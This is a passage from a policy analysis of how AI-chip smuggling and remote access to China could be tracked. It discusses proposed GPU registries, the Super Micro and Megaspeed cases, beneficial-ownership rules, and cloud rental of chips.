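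The study predicts that a globally enforced registry would probably reduce smuggling immediately. This seems optimistic, because the part of the policy that is easy to introduce covers Nvidia's own sales, which Nvidia already records. The registry would add the most by covering second-hand sales between companies abroad, but its legal basis is weakest there.

In its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), the Future of Life Institute asked for a registry of large clusters inside the United States, including the individual GPUs in each. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, was responding to a BIS plan to collect information from AI developers under President Biden's executive order on AI. It adopted the order's definition of a large cluster: machines linked by fast connections in one data centre that can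 in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At the H100's 8-bit speed, that takes about 50,500 GPUs. The registry would not cover the 2,000 GPUs in Johor, which are outside the United States and far too few to meet the definition.

The institute noted that this threshold might be too high, because a cluster of that size could carry out 10²⁶ operations, the amount that triggered the order's reporting duties, in about 11 days. It suggested that 10¹⁹ operations per second might be more appropriate, which would cover clusters as small as about 5,050 H100s. A company could still stay below either threshold by spreading its GPUs across several buildings.

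Its plan included some protection against resale. Chip makers would report large purchases along with identity checks on the buyers, cloud providers would report the type and number of chips in their data centres, and companies with large clusters would have to tell BIS when they sold a significant number of chips. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so a registry would now need another legal basis.

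Another proposal would have an independent international non-profit, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database (OHGOOD), run the register instead of governments. Its designers favour publishing the register by default so that journalists and competitors could spot entries that looked wrong. Companies would have to prove their identity when they opened an account and report each transfer within, for example, seven days. The register would also cover rentals. Small sales to low-risk buyers could go untracked, but the register would keep the retailer's order number in case one of the chips turned up somewhere unexpected.

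OHGOOD also offers the most concrete incentive to report. The chip's maker would pay a deposit of perhaps 5% of its price, and the organisation would return this in five yearly instalments to whoever owned the chip when each instalment was due. On a $40,000 GPU, that is $2,000, or $400 a year. A second-hand buyer who didn't register would lose the remaining payments, and officials would know to look for any chip whose deposit went unclaimed. This might be enough to get an honest buyer to register, but a smuggler would accept losing $400 a year.

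| Proposal | Who keeps the registry | Chips covered | Duty to report resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | International consortium of governments | Data-centre AI chips, perhaps without small individual purchases | Every resale |
| Convergence Analysis | BIS | High-end AI chips | Every transfer, if the US expands its rules on foreign sales |
| Future of Life Institute | BIS | GPUs in large US clusters | Large sales by companies with such clusters |
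| OHGOOD | Independent international non-profit | Chips that could do a significant part of training a high-risk model | Every transfer, with a lighter record for low-risk buyers |

IAPS's *AI chip smuggling into China* also recommends a chip registry to US policymakers, among other measures. Sastry and co-authors discuss an international registry in their survey of ways to govern computing power, which Shavit cites.

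No government appears to have adopted a full registry of this kind by early December 2026. The monthly US reports on chips sent to Malaysia and the other four added countries lack serial numbers and don't cover what happens to the chips after delivery. Malaysia has reportedly introduced a duty to disclose GPU imports, which would leave the same gap after delivery unless it also covered later sales inside the country.

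### One server and six owners

Suppose a full registry exists, and consider one of the 250 servers in Johor. It contains eight H100s, and everyone reports honestly until the Singapore company sells the server second-hand.

| Event | Actual owner | Registered owner |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia has eight GPUs made | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| A server builder buys them and puts them in a server | Server builder | Server builder |
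| A distributor buys the server | Distributor | Distributor |
| The Singapore company buys it for Johor | Singapore company | Singapore company |
| A second-hand buyer takes it over, and nobody reports the sale | Second-hand buyer | Singapore company |
| The second-hand buyer sells it to a third company, which tries to register | Third company | Singapore company |

After the unreported sale, the registry entry is out of date, but nothing in it looks wrong. It is complete, both parties confirmed the last recorded transfer, and the company it names is real and did buy the server.

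The registry detects the error in the last row, when the third company tries to register a purchase from a seller that isn't the registered owner. The registry would refuse the transfer and could ask the Singapore company what had happened. One honest later buyer can expose an earlier sale that two other companies hid. Buyers would have more reason to insist on registration if Nvidia refused warranty repairs on unregistered GPUs, or if banks refused to lend against them. But if the server goes to someone who never plans to register, repair or resell it openly, the registry may list the Singapore company as the owner until the GPUs are obsolete.

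An unreported sale higher up the chain leaves a different trace. If the distributor had sold the server secretly, the registry would still list it as the distributor's stock. Distributors don't normally keep expensive servers for two years while newer models come out, so auditors could look for old stock and ask to see it.

### Resale that moves the chip and resale in place

What happens to the server after the sale determines whether a location check can help. If the second-hand buyer ships it to Shanghai, the GPUs stop responding to the Singapore landmark, or respond too slowly, and an inspector in Johor finds an empty space in the rack. The failed check shows that something is wrong with eight particular GPUs, and officials can use the registry to find the company to question. The Singapore company might be innocent, for example if thieves took the server, but it should at least have noticed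 the loss.

If the buyer moves the server to Jakarta instead, it would still pass a check that only has to exclude China, and discovering the move would depend on an inspector.

If the buyer leaves the server where it is, even an inspector won't notice the sale, because the server still passes every physical test. The registry still lists the seller as the owner.

This can happen to all 2,000 GPUs as easily as to eight, since nobody has to move them. It doesn't require a sale either. A lender could acquire the GPUs overnight if the borrower defaults and the loan gives the lender the right to take them over.

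The people who can detect a resale in place are the ones who handle its paperwork. The Malaysian operator will probably see a new name on the hosting contract, and the insurer may have to rewrite the policy. A registry could ask the operator to confirm every few months which company owns each rack, so that the buyer and seller would need the operator's help to hide a sale. None of the proposals above makes this confirmation a condition of a transfer. The check could also fail, because the Singapore company could keep the hosting contract in its own name and pass the bills to the buyer. The payments between them would then be the best remaining evidence.

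### The Super Micro indictment

The biggest public test of these ideas is a criminal case. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed the indictment of three people linked to Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Super Micro noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it was not a defendant.

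The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged chain:

1. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use.
2. Super Micro shipped the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, to its facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1.
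3. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes.
4. The boxes went to customers in China.

Prosecutors say that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often call this a $2.5 billion smuggling scheme, but the department's announcement doesn't give the total diverted, which could be much more than $510 million. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Company-1 was a Thai corporation and that the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving the banned hardware.

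A registry with double confirmation would have recorded the first sale without difficulty, because Company-1 did order the servers and people on both sides of the sale allegedly wanted the paperwork to look right. The registry would have correctly listed Company-1 as the owner at first, but it would have kept listing Company-1 after the servers reached China.

Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious as the purchases grew. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment, describes how the team paused shipments and ordered audits. The next table lists how the defendants and their associates allegedly responded to each check, and what would have been harder to fake.

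| Check | Alleged answer | Harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Holds on shipments | Liaw and Chang worked to have them lifted | Approval from someone outside sales |
| Whether Company-1 had space for the servers | False data-centre leases | Electricity bills, confirmation from the landlord |
| Super Micro's audits, including one in August 2025 | A "friendly" auditor, controlled access and dummy servers | Signed replies from a random sample |
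| Commerce Department inspection in December 2025 | More dummy servers, with serial-number stickers moved using a hair dryer | Signed replies from a random sample |

The question about space was a good one. Assuming roughly that a server costs $300,000 and draws 10 kilowatts, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers, which together need about 83 megawatts. A company can easily forge a lease, but it is much harder to fake a history of paying for that much electricity, and the utility has its own copy of the bills.

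Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of dummy servers. Company-1's real servers were supposedly in warehouses, which made the deception easier because nobody expects a boxed server to answer a network challenge. Inspectors could have asked to unpack and switch on 20 servers of their choice. A registry would have strengthened this test by supplying the serial numbers and public keys those servers should have. It would also have given inspectors reason to ask why a company was buying hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs and leaving them in storage.

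A check of documents may reveal little. In 2024, a Super Micro board member examined 11 export transactions for an internal investigation and found no evidence of diversion. According to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, dates in the court records indicate that the alleged scheme was already running at the time.

The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. He entered the plea in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware gives his sentencing date as 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer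 disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which might produce documents useful to the defence. Chang remains a fugitive. Sun's plea makes the central allegations considerably more credible, but prosecutors have yet to prove the case against Liaw and Chang.

In August 2026 Super Micro announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. Gerut points out that the company published few details and that other inquiries were continuing, including one in Taiwan and one by the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

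In a smaller case, Alan Hao Hsu, from the Houston area, and his company Hao Global have already pleaded guilty to smuggling charges after buying or trying to buy $160.8 million of H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina. Covering Katy News reports that Hao Global had been inactive for almost ten years when it began ordering GPUs in October 2024, and that its office suite was vacant. The GPUs travelled through Singapore and Malaysia with false shipping papers, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. More than $50 million of the money came from companies and people with ties to China, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

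A registry would have listed Hao Global as the owner, so officials would have learned very little from it about who was paying. But it could have drawn attention to the buyer sooner. A dormant company with no data centre and almost no staff had acquired $10.8 million of GPUs in its first purchase, and a simple rule comparing new owners' purchases with their past business would have flagged it.

### How many chips have smugglers diverted?

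Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, and the available estimates measure different things. CNAS (2023) studied possible smuggling routes and judged that smugglers linked to China could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried.

CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers took the public cases, allowed for doubts about each, and used a probabilistic model to extrapolate to the whole trade. If the median is roughly right, the earlier range was too low by the following year. But the extrapolation depends heavily on what share of smuggling becomes public, which nobody knows.

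Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, added up the allegations and got a total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025. (This unit counts chips of different power as the number of H100s with the same computing capacity.) That is about a quarter of the estimated computing power that China made itself or imported legally. Epoch AI calls the figure "neither a ceiling nor a floor" on actual smuggling. It may be too high because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, or too low because successful smugglers avoid publicity.

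CNAS counts chips smuggled in a single year, while Epoch AI adds up computing power over several years, so subtracting the CNAS median from Epoch AI's total would not show how many chips were smuggled in the other years. Epoch AI also makes a separate estimate of the resale market from reports on the number of vendors and the size of their deals. This estimate draws partly on CNAS's work, so any agreement between it and the CNAS estimate would be weaker confirmation than it seemed.

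A registry could replace some of this guesswork with a list of serial numbers for chips that auditors could not find, but only if those chips had been registered. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and Shavit warned that governments might not be able to locate many of them.

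## From the registered owner to the beneficial controller

Even if the registry entry for the Johor GPUs is correct and the Singapore company owns all 2,000, officials still have to find X, the company's unknown beneficial controller. The law has several tests for beneficial control, and they can give different answers for the same company.

### Shares, influence and headquarters

The simplest test is to add up the shares held by the parties in question and compare the total with a threshold percentage. The Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 US law against anonymous companies, sets the threshold at 25%. BIS sets it at 50% in its affiliates rule, which covers companies owned by blacklisted ones. This test is easy to apply if the share register is accurate, but it misses control that doesn't come from shares.

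The same Act also counts anyone with "substantial control" as a beneficial owner, even if they hold no shares. Senior officers qualify, as does anyone who can appoint or remove them, choose most of the board, or strongly influence important decisions. This test comes closest to identifying the beneficial controller, but it is also the hardest to apply. Someone has to read the contracts and judge how much influence they give, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about that.

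BIS's headquarters test depends only on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. Long ownership chains through tax havens don't defeat it, because a company registered in the Cayman Islands may still be headquartered in China. The test works less well when a company has several minority shareholders and no parent.

Control also matters under the November 2026 rule on remote access, which takes account of a foreign data centre's customers. The wording quoted by Holland & Knight refers to "persons located in" a listed country, so it covers individuals as well as companies. In Johor, the developer would clearly count as a customer. The Singapore company might also count, since it pays the Malaysian operator for space.

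### The affiliates rule

Until September 2025, a subsidiary that BIS had not listed by name generally escaped the restrictions on its listed parent. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the affiliates rule then extended those restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. Their stakes are added together, so holdings of 30% and 20% by two listed companies are enough. According to the rule's text in the Federal Register, BIS took the threshold from long-standing Treasury practice to limit the burden on business.

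The rule is currently suspended. It took effect on 29 September 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it from 10 November in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). BIS later extended the suspension, which Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) links to an extension of the US trade truce with China. The rule will return on 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts again, and National Law Review expects it to remain a bargaining tool either way.

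In a chain of ownership, each company that meets the threshold counts as a restricted owner of the next, so a listed firm's economic share doesn't determine whether the rule applies. Suppose a listed firm owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the Singapore company. The listed firm's economic share is only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, but the rule covers the Singapore company. If the listed firm instead owns 49% of the holding company, which owns all of the Singapore company, its economic share is 49%, but the rule doesn't apply.

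If exporters know that a listed party owns part of a foreign customer but can't tell whether its share reaches 50%, they must find out, get a licence or identify an exception that applies. BIS calls this warning sign Red Flag 29. It helps only once the exporter has discovered the listed shareholder.

### How X can stay below the threshold

Suppose that X is a Chinese company on the Entity List, and that the Singapore company has these shareholders:

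| Shareholder | Stake | On the Entity List? | Who decides its vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 24% | Yes | X |
| Second listed company | 24% | Yes | The company itself |
| First friend of X | 20% | No | X |
| Second friend of X | 20% | No | X |
| Investment fund | 12% | No | The fund itself |

X controls 64% of the votes and can choose the board, although on paper no shareholder owns 25% or more. The two listed companies together own 48%, just below the affiliates rule's threshold. The Singapore company also has no obvious parent, so an exporter might answer the headquarters question with "Singapore".

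It matters why the friends vote with X. If they are nominees who hold the shares for X's benefit, X really owns 64%, and the affiliates rule would apply once it was in force. The share register doesn't show this, so the exporter would need better evidence of who owns the shares. But the friends may have paid for the shares themselves and kept the dividends, while promising to vote as X wishes. X would then own only 24%, and the rule would not apply automatically even if BIS had a copy of the promise. Covering this arrangement would require a test of control.

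X may not need shares to have control. At roughly $300,000 per server, the 250 servers in Johor cost about $75 million. Suppose a founder owns the whole Singapore company, but a lender provided $68 million of that. Under the loan, the company can't sell the GPUs, borrow elsewhere or accept a new customer without the lender's consent, and the lender can take the GPUs if the company misses a payment. Only the founder would meet any percentage test for ownership, but the founder would need the lender's permission for almost any important decision.

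Ordinary banks also take security and restrict sales of the assets they finance, so these terms alone don't show that the lender controls the borrower. The veto over customers is more suspicious, since it lets the lender influence who uses the GPUs. An official would also want to know whether the founder could realistically refinance the loan with another lender.

An exclusive contract can have a similar effect. If one customer takes all of a company's computing capacity for five years and pays in advance, it is probably the operational user. Whether the customer also directs the company depends on what the company can refuse to do, which is not much if it has no other income.

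### Aircraft held in trust

Aircraft registries were dealing with hidden owners long before GPUs became a concern. Like a GPU, an aircraft is expensive, has a serial number, and can change hands without changing its appearance.

A foreigner who can't register an aircraft in the United States directly can use a trust. A US trustee takes legal title, and the foreigner keeps the benefit of the aircraft. The register then correctly lists the trustee as owner, though the trustee may never have seen the aircraft. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules allow foreigners no more than 25% of the power to influence the trustee, but the FAA can apply this test of control only if it knows about the arrangement. In 2013 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA lacked key information on about 5,600 aircraft in such trusts, more than half of the total.

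The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the registry again in 2020. It found that the FAA generally relied on applicants to certify their own eligibility and did not verify key information. GAO also warned that trusts and opaque companies could conceal the person who ultimately owned and controlled an aircraft. It recommended that the FAA collect and verify more information about owners.

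Regular renewal helped with the simpler problem of outdated entries. In 2010 the FAA estimated that about a third of its 357,000 aircraft records were inaccurate, and it began to require owners to renew their registrations every three years. By 2020 the registry had about 300,000 aircraft, probably in part because outdated entries had expired. A chip registry could adopt the same rule. If the Singapore company sold a server and stopped renewing its entry, officials would have a reason to ask where the server was. Renewal would not reveal who was behind a trustee or shell company that kept renewing its entry.

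### Verifying company owners

The United Kingdom opened a public register of the people who control its companies in 2016, with little checking at first. Global Witness, a campaign group, analysed the entries in 2018 and found about 4,000 owners listed as under two years old. Most were presumably typing errors, and a computer can reject such entries.

A plausible false name is harder to catch. Since 2020, British banks, lawyers and accountants have had to report differences between the register and what they know about their clients. In November 2025 the UK began to require directors and registered controllers to verify their identities, with existing ones phased in over a year. Identity checks make invented people much harder to register, but a real person who signs documents for someone else would pass. Reports from banks are more useful for catching that person, because a bank may know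 who gives the payment instructions.

The United States has instead narrowed its ownership reporting rules. The Corporate Transparency Act would have required more than 30 million companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, which left only foreign companies registered to do business there. Those companies no longer have to name owners who are US persons. A dormant US company such as Hao Global, which ordered GPUs while its office was vacant, would not have to file a report now. The Singapore company would have to file only if it registered to do business in a US state.

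### Ownership checks for H200 sales

BIS brought beneficial owners into chip licensing in January 2026 with its rule on sales of the H200 and similar chips to China. The rule requires the ultimate consignee to screen customers, including through checks on beneficial owners. It also requires an independent US laboratory to test the chips before export.

Performance tests are much more reliable than ownership checks. A laboratory can measure a chip's performance without relying on the buyer, but an ownership check starts with what a company discloses about itself. A consignee that sells computing also has a commercial reason to accept the customers it screens. The requirement is still useful, because a company that lies in answer to a direct question is easier to prosecute than one that was never asked. But the rule applies to chips going to China and Macau, so it would not have covered a Singapore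 company buying GPUs for Malaysia.

### Megaspeed, Swiftdata and Apex

Megaspeed International bought Nvidia hardware for data centres in Southeast Asia and rented much of the computing to Alibaba. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and the company denies wrongdoing.

NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* puts Megaspeed's Nvidia purchases at about $4.6 billion, based on Bloomberg's review of trade records. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* gives a larger figure, from a Reuters report on internal company records. Those records cover deposits, loans and data-centre agreements as well as equipment orders, so the two totals don't measure the same thing. The internal records do not identify the end-users or show that hardware went to China.

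Swiftdata, another Singapore company, owns Megaspeed. Reporters from The Straits Times went to Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 and found what appeared to be an interior design firm, whose co-founder denied knowing either company. The Business Times' *英伟达芯片审查风波中，阿里巴巴与Megaspeed的融资联系经由新马子公司被追踪* (2026), a translation of the newspaper's report, describes the visit. Swiftdata's only director, Tan Yong Pong, is also Megaspeed's chairman and chief executive.

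Small holding companies often have a single director and an address at someone else's office, so neither fact shows wrongdoing. But an exporter who stopped tracing ownership at Swiftdata would learn little. If a form asked for the ultimate parent's headquarters, the answer could be "Singapore", and the exporter would still not know who had chosen the director.

Apex Enterprise Solutions is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* cites an unnamed source who said Apex prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion to rent computing, and took a pledge over some of their assets in return. The source said such prepayments are common between data-centre firms and their customers.

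Corporate records corroborate the pledge. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) found that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, signed it on 18 June 2024 and that it was still active on 11 November 2026. The pledge covers specified IT and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights. CNA, citing the Financial Times, says more broadly that it covers Speedmatrix's entire business. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024, but the filings don't disclose the value of Apex's claim.

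The same records trace Apex's ownership to a Cayman Islands company and then to Alibaba Group Holding, also incorporated in the Cayman Islands. Because Alibaba has its headquarters in China, the headquarters test would classify Apex correctly, but an exporter would learn nothing from it about Apex's relationship with Megaspeed.

Culper Research, a short-seller that stood to profit from a fall in Nvidia's share price, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's GPU purchases through Apex. The $4.2 billion prepayment is not directly comparable with the $4.6 billion of purchases, because some of the prepayment went to other companies and the two figures may cover different periods.

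The internal records list a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both work out to about $3.45 million per system. If the systems were of similar value, the customer put up close to the full price in advance. This is an inference, because the published descriptions don't explain how the parties calculated either sum.

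Even if Apex supplied nearly all the money, that would not make Alibaba the beneficial controller. The Straits Times describes security that Apex could use if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. Neither its report nor CNA's describes a right to appoint directors, veto customers or run the company. On the public evidence, Alibaba was a major customer with a claim on some of the hardware and probably a lot of bargaining power, though the contracts might show more.

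### What the Entity List rule establishes

Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) gives the official timeline from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials did an on-site check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges in the statement.

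The published accounts don't give the result of the site check or the number of GPUs the agents saw. If the agents visited only Megaspeed's Singapore premises, they may have seen very few, because trade records from Sayari, a corporate-intelligence company, list the Malaysian and Indonesian subsidiaries as the main recipients of Megaspeed's shipments.

On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex, Speedmatrix and three other companies to the Entity List. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) links to the rule, Federal Register document 2026-23999. BIS cites a "significant risk" that the companies could divert advanced computing products to unauthorised users, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS does not say in the rule that diversion occurred.

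The case against Apex is especially hard to assess. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* reports that the specific findings behind Apex's listing are unclear, and that Washington had allowed this kind of computing rental for years. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that an unnamed Commerce official said only that all the companies had some link to Megaspeed.

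Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing would have much effect on Nvidia chips. Most of them are made in Taiwan, and BIS had left out Footnote 4, which extends an Entity List restriction to certain foreign-made goods. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips. BIS also rejects McGuire's reading, and it seems to be right about the most advanced chips, since National Law Review confirms that the worldwide rule is still in place.

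The suspension of the affiliates rule leaves a clearer gap. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts list seven subsidiaries, including a 99%-owned one in Indonesia and a wholly owned one in Australia. BIS named companies only in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, so these two appear to be unlisted. The affiliates rule would cover both automatically if it returned on 10 January 2027. Until then, Megaspeed's listing does not extend to the Indonesian subsidiary, although shipments there may still need a licence because of their destination. Even if the rule returned, it would not cover Megaspeed's US subsidiary, because it applies only to foreign companies.

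The restrictions would not apply to Alibaba either. They pass down from a listed owner to the companies it owns, so listing Apex does not restrict Apex's parent. Apex's security interest over Speedmatrix also does not count as ownership.

### What three kinds of inquiry would have shown

Regular location checks would have helped most in testing the central allegation, that chips went to China. If nearly all of Megaspeed's GPUs had returned fast, signed replies to landmarks in Southeast Asia, a large diversion would look much less likely. If thousands had stopped replying at one site, officials could have visited it in 2025. Megaspeed said in November 2026 that it had hired a US law firm to lead a full inventory of its GPUs. Signed replies would strengthen that inventory, but the replies from the GPUs in Malaysia would be the same whether Swiftdata, Apex or somebody else directed their owner.

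A registry would have shown which company was supposed to own each GPU. Business Today carries the headline of a report about restricted Nvidia chips at a Shanghai data centre allegedly linked to Megaspeed. With serial numbers from those machines, officials could have looked up the last registered owner in it instead of reconstructing the sales.

The registry might also have shown where a shipment of Nvidia baseboards (circuit boards that hold several GPUs) came from. The shipment reached Speedmatrix on 18 November 2025, five months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The boards could have come from Megaspeed's existing stock or from a reseller, and a record of transfers would show which.

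The registry would probably have relied on Megaspeed's word, though, and listed Swiftdata as the ultimate parent. It might also have omitted Apex's pledge, since the main proposals for chip registries focus on owners and users, not lenders. The FAA's aircraft registry records lenders' claims on aircraft. A chip registry could do the same with one extra field, which in this case would have pointed officials to an Alibaba subsidiary.

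Journalists found the pledge, Swiftdata's director and Apex's parents in company records, without examining any chips. The most direct evidence about control came from Singapore's authorities, who could question the people involved. According to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*, the Singapore government described Alice Huang as a former chief executive, chairman and one of the main controllers of Megaspeed. Police concluded that she had deliberately given false information to play down her role, and they issued a stern warning. They did not find enough evidence that she had made false statements about server purchases.

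Huang left Megaspeed's board in 2023, on the day Tan joined it. A 2024 list of directors would therefore have omitted her, although she was still chief executive when investigators interviewed her in June 2025. A substantial-control test would have counted her as a beneficial owner because of that job, even if she owned no shares.

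## Remote access and the control of chips without possession

A company can rent GPUs over the internet and use them without owning them or having staff in the country where they are located. Neither a location check nor an ownership record identifies who is using rented GPUs.

### From whole clusters to hourly rental

The largest customers rent dedicated clusters, groups of linked servers that the operator reserves for one customer, usually for months or years. The customer's engineers get administrator access, install their own software and run whatever they like. The operator supplies power, cooling and repairs, and may know little about the work beyond how much electricity the servers use and how much data goes in and out.

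The smallest customers open an account and pay by the hour. The cloud company's software assigns them a free machine, and somebody else may be using the same GPU minutes after they finish. *Loopholes help Chinese companies get US chips*, an article from the early years of the controls, reports that AI-Galaxy, a Shanghai cloud service, charged $10 an hour for eight Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. AI-Galaxy had bought its chips before the US ban. The article also reports that iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company that could not buy US chips after 2019, paid other companies for access to A100s.

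In both cases the customer uploads code and data, starts a job and downloads the result. The upload can be the hardest part if the dataset is very large. Huang and Lin reported in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025) that some Chinese companies have flown the data abroad on hard drives in suitcases. The GPUs stay in place while the data and the finished model cross borders.

### Resellers and investors

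A reseller rents GPUs in bulk and rents them out again in smaller amounts or for shorter periods. This is useful because a small developer can't commit to 50 servers for two years, and a data centre may not want to bill 300 small developers. However, the data centre's records may then list the reseller as the only customer, and the reseller's own customer may be another reseller.

Investors also buy GPUs to rent them out. Huang and Lin describe a fund that lined up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. One investor, a director of a Malaysian family office, put in $5 million in January 2025 after hearing that the fund should act before the rules tightened.

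In an earlier case, reported by NDTV citing the Wall Street Journal, a former bitcoin miner named Derek Aw persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for H100 servers. In June 2024 his company put more than 300 of them in a data centre in Brisbane, Australia, which is more than 2,400 H100s at eight GPUs per server. Three weeks later, a company in Beijing was using them. Tracing the servers' ownership would probably have led an investigator to Aw's company and its investors, but not to the company in Beijing.

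### Why a rented chip passes every check

Suppose that the cloud reseller in the Johor example rents the 2,000 H100s to a Malaysian university on Monday and to the developer with the Chinese parent on Tuesday. On Tuesday:

- the GPUs still return signed replies to the Singapore landmark in 2 ms;
- the registry still lists the Singapore company as their owner;
- an inspector still finds 250 working servers with the right serial numbers;
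- the Singapore company still has the same shareholders and directors.

All of these results are correct, and nobody had to forge a document or steal a key to get them. Renting out chips changes neither their location nor their legal owner, so it leaves no error to find, whereas a secret resale makes the registry wrong and an honest buyer may later expose it.

The landmark times the GPU's reply, and that time doesn't depend on where the user is. A data centre could time its customer's connection in the same way, but if the customer logged in through a rented computer in Singapore, the timing would reveal only that computer's location.

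A registry could record tenants as well as owners, and the proposed OHGOOD register would cover rentals. That might work for a two-year lease, but an entry for an hourly rental would often be out of date before anyone read it. For hourly rentals, officials would do better to ask the cloud company for its account records.

### When a lease amounts to control

A customer who rents one GPU for an afternoon controls what it computes only for that afternoon. The developer would have far more control if it leased all 2,000 Johor GPUs for five years, paid in advance, and was the only party with the passwords. If the GPUs would be nearly worthless by the end of the lease, the Singapore company would keep little more than legal title.

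Accountants draw a similar line under the international standard IFRS 16, which says a contract contains a lease if the customer has the right to control the use of an identified asset. The customer must be entitled to substantially all the economic benefits of using the asset and be able to direct how it is used. An asset does not count as identified if the supplier can freely substitute another machine and gains from doing so. The five-year contract would probably be a lease under this test, but an ordinary hourly rental would not.

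| Contract term | Short rental | Lease that amounts to control |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Hours or weeks | Most of the chips' useful life |
| Machines | Any that are free | Particular servers reserved for one customer |
| Ending the service | Provider can stop at short notice | Provider can stop only if the customer breaks the contract |
| Cost of idle chips | Provider pays | Customer pays |

Even with the five-year lease, the developer has less control over the GPUs than someone who physically possesses them. If the Malaysian government ordered the operator to cut off the developer, the work would stop within minutes, while a smuggled server in Shanghai would keep running. This is a reason to worry less about rentals than about smuggling, though the developer would keep any model it had already trained and downloaded.

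### INF Tech's GPUs in Jakarta

The Wall Street Journal traced one rental in detail in an article that Mayer Brown's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* (2025) dates to 12 November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* sets out the transactions:

1. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a Californian company that builds AI servers.
2. Aivres found a customer for Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. The customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up developing AI for finance and health.
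3. INF Tech signed a contract with Indosat.
4. Indosat bought 32 Nvidia GB200 server racks from Aivres for about $100 million and installed them at its site in Jakarta.

Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, so Indosat bought 2,304 GPUs for about $43,000 each, a price that includes the rest of the rack. Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* dates the sale by Aivres to mid-2024. The servers were in place by October 2025, and INF Tech planned to use them for financial modelling and scientific work such as drug discovery.

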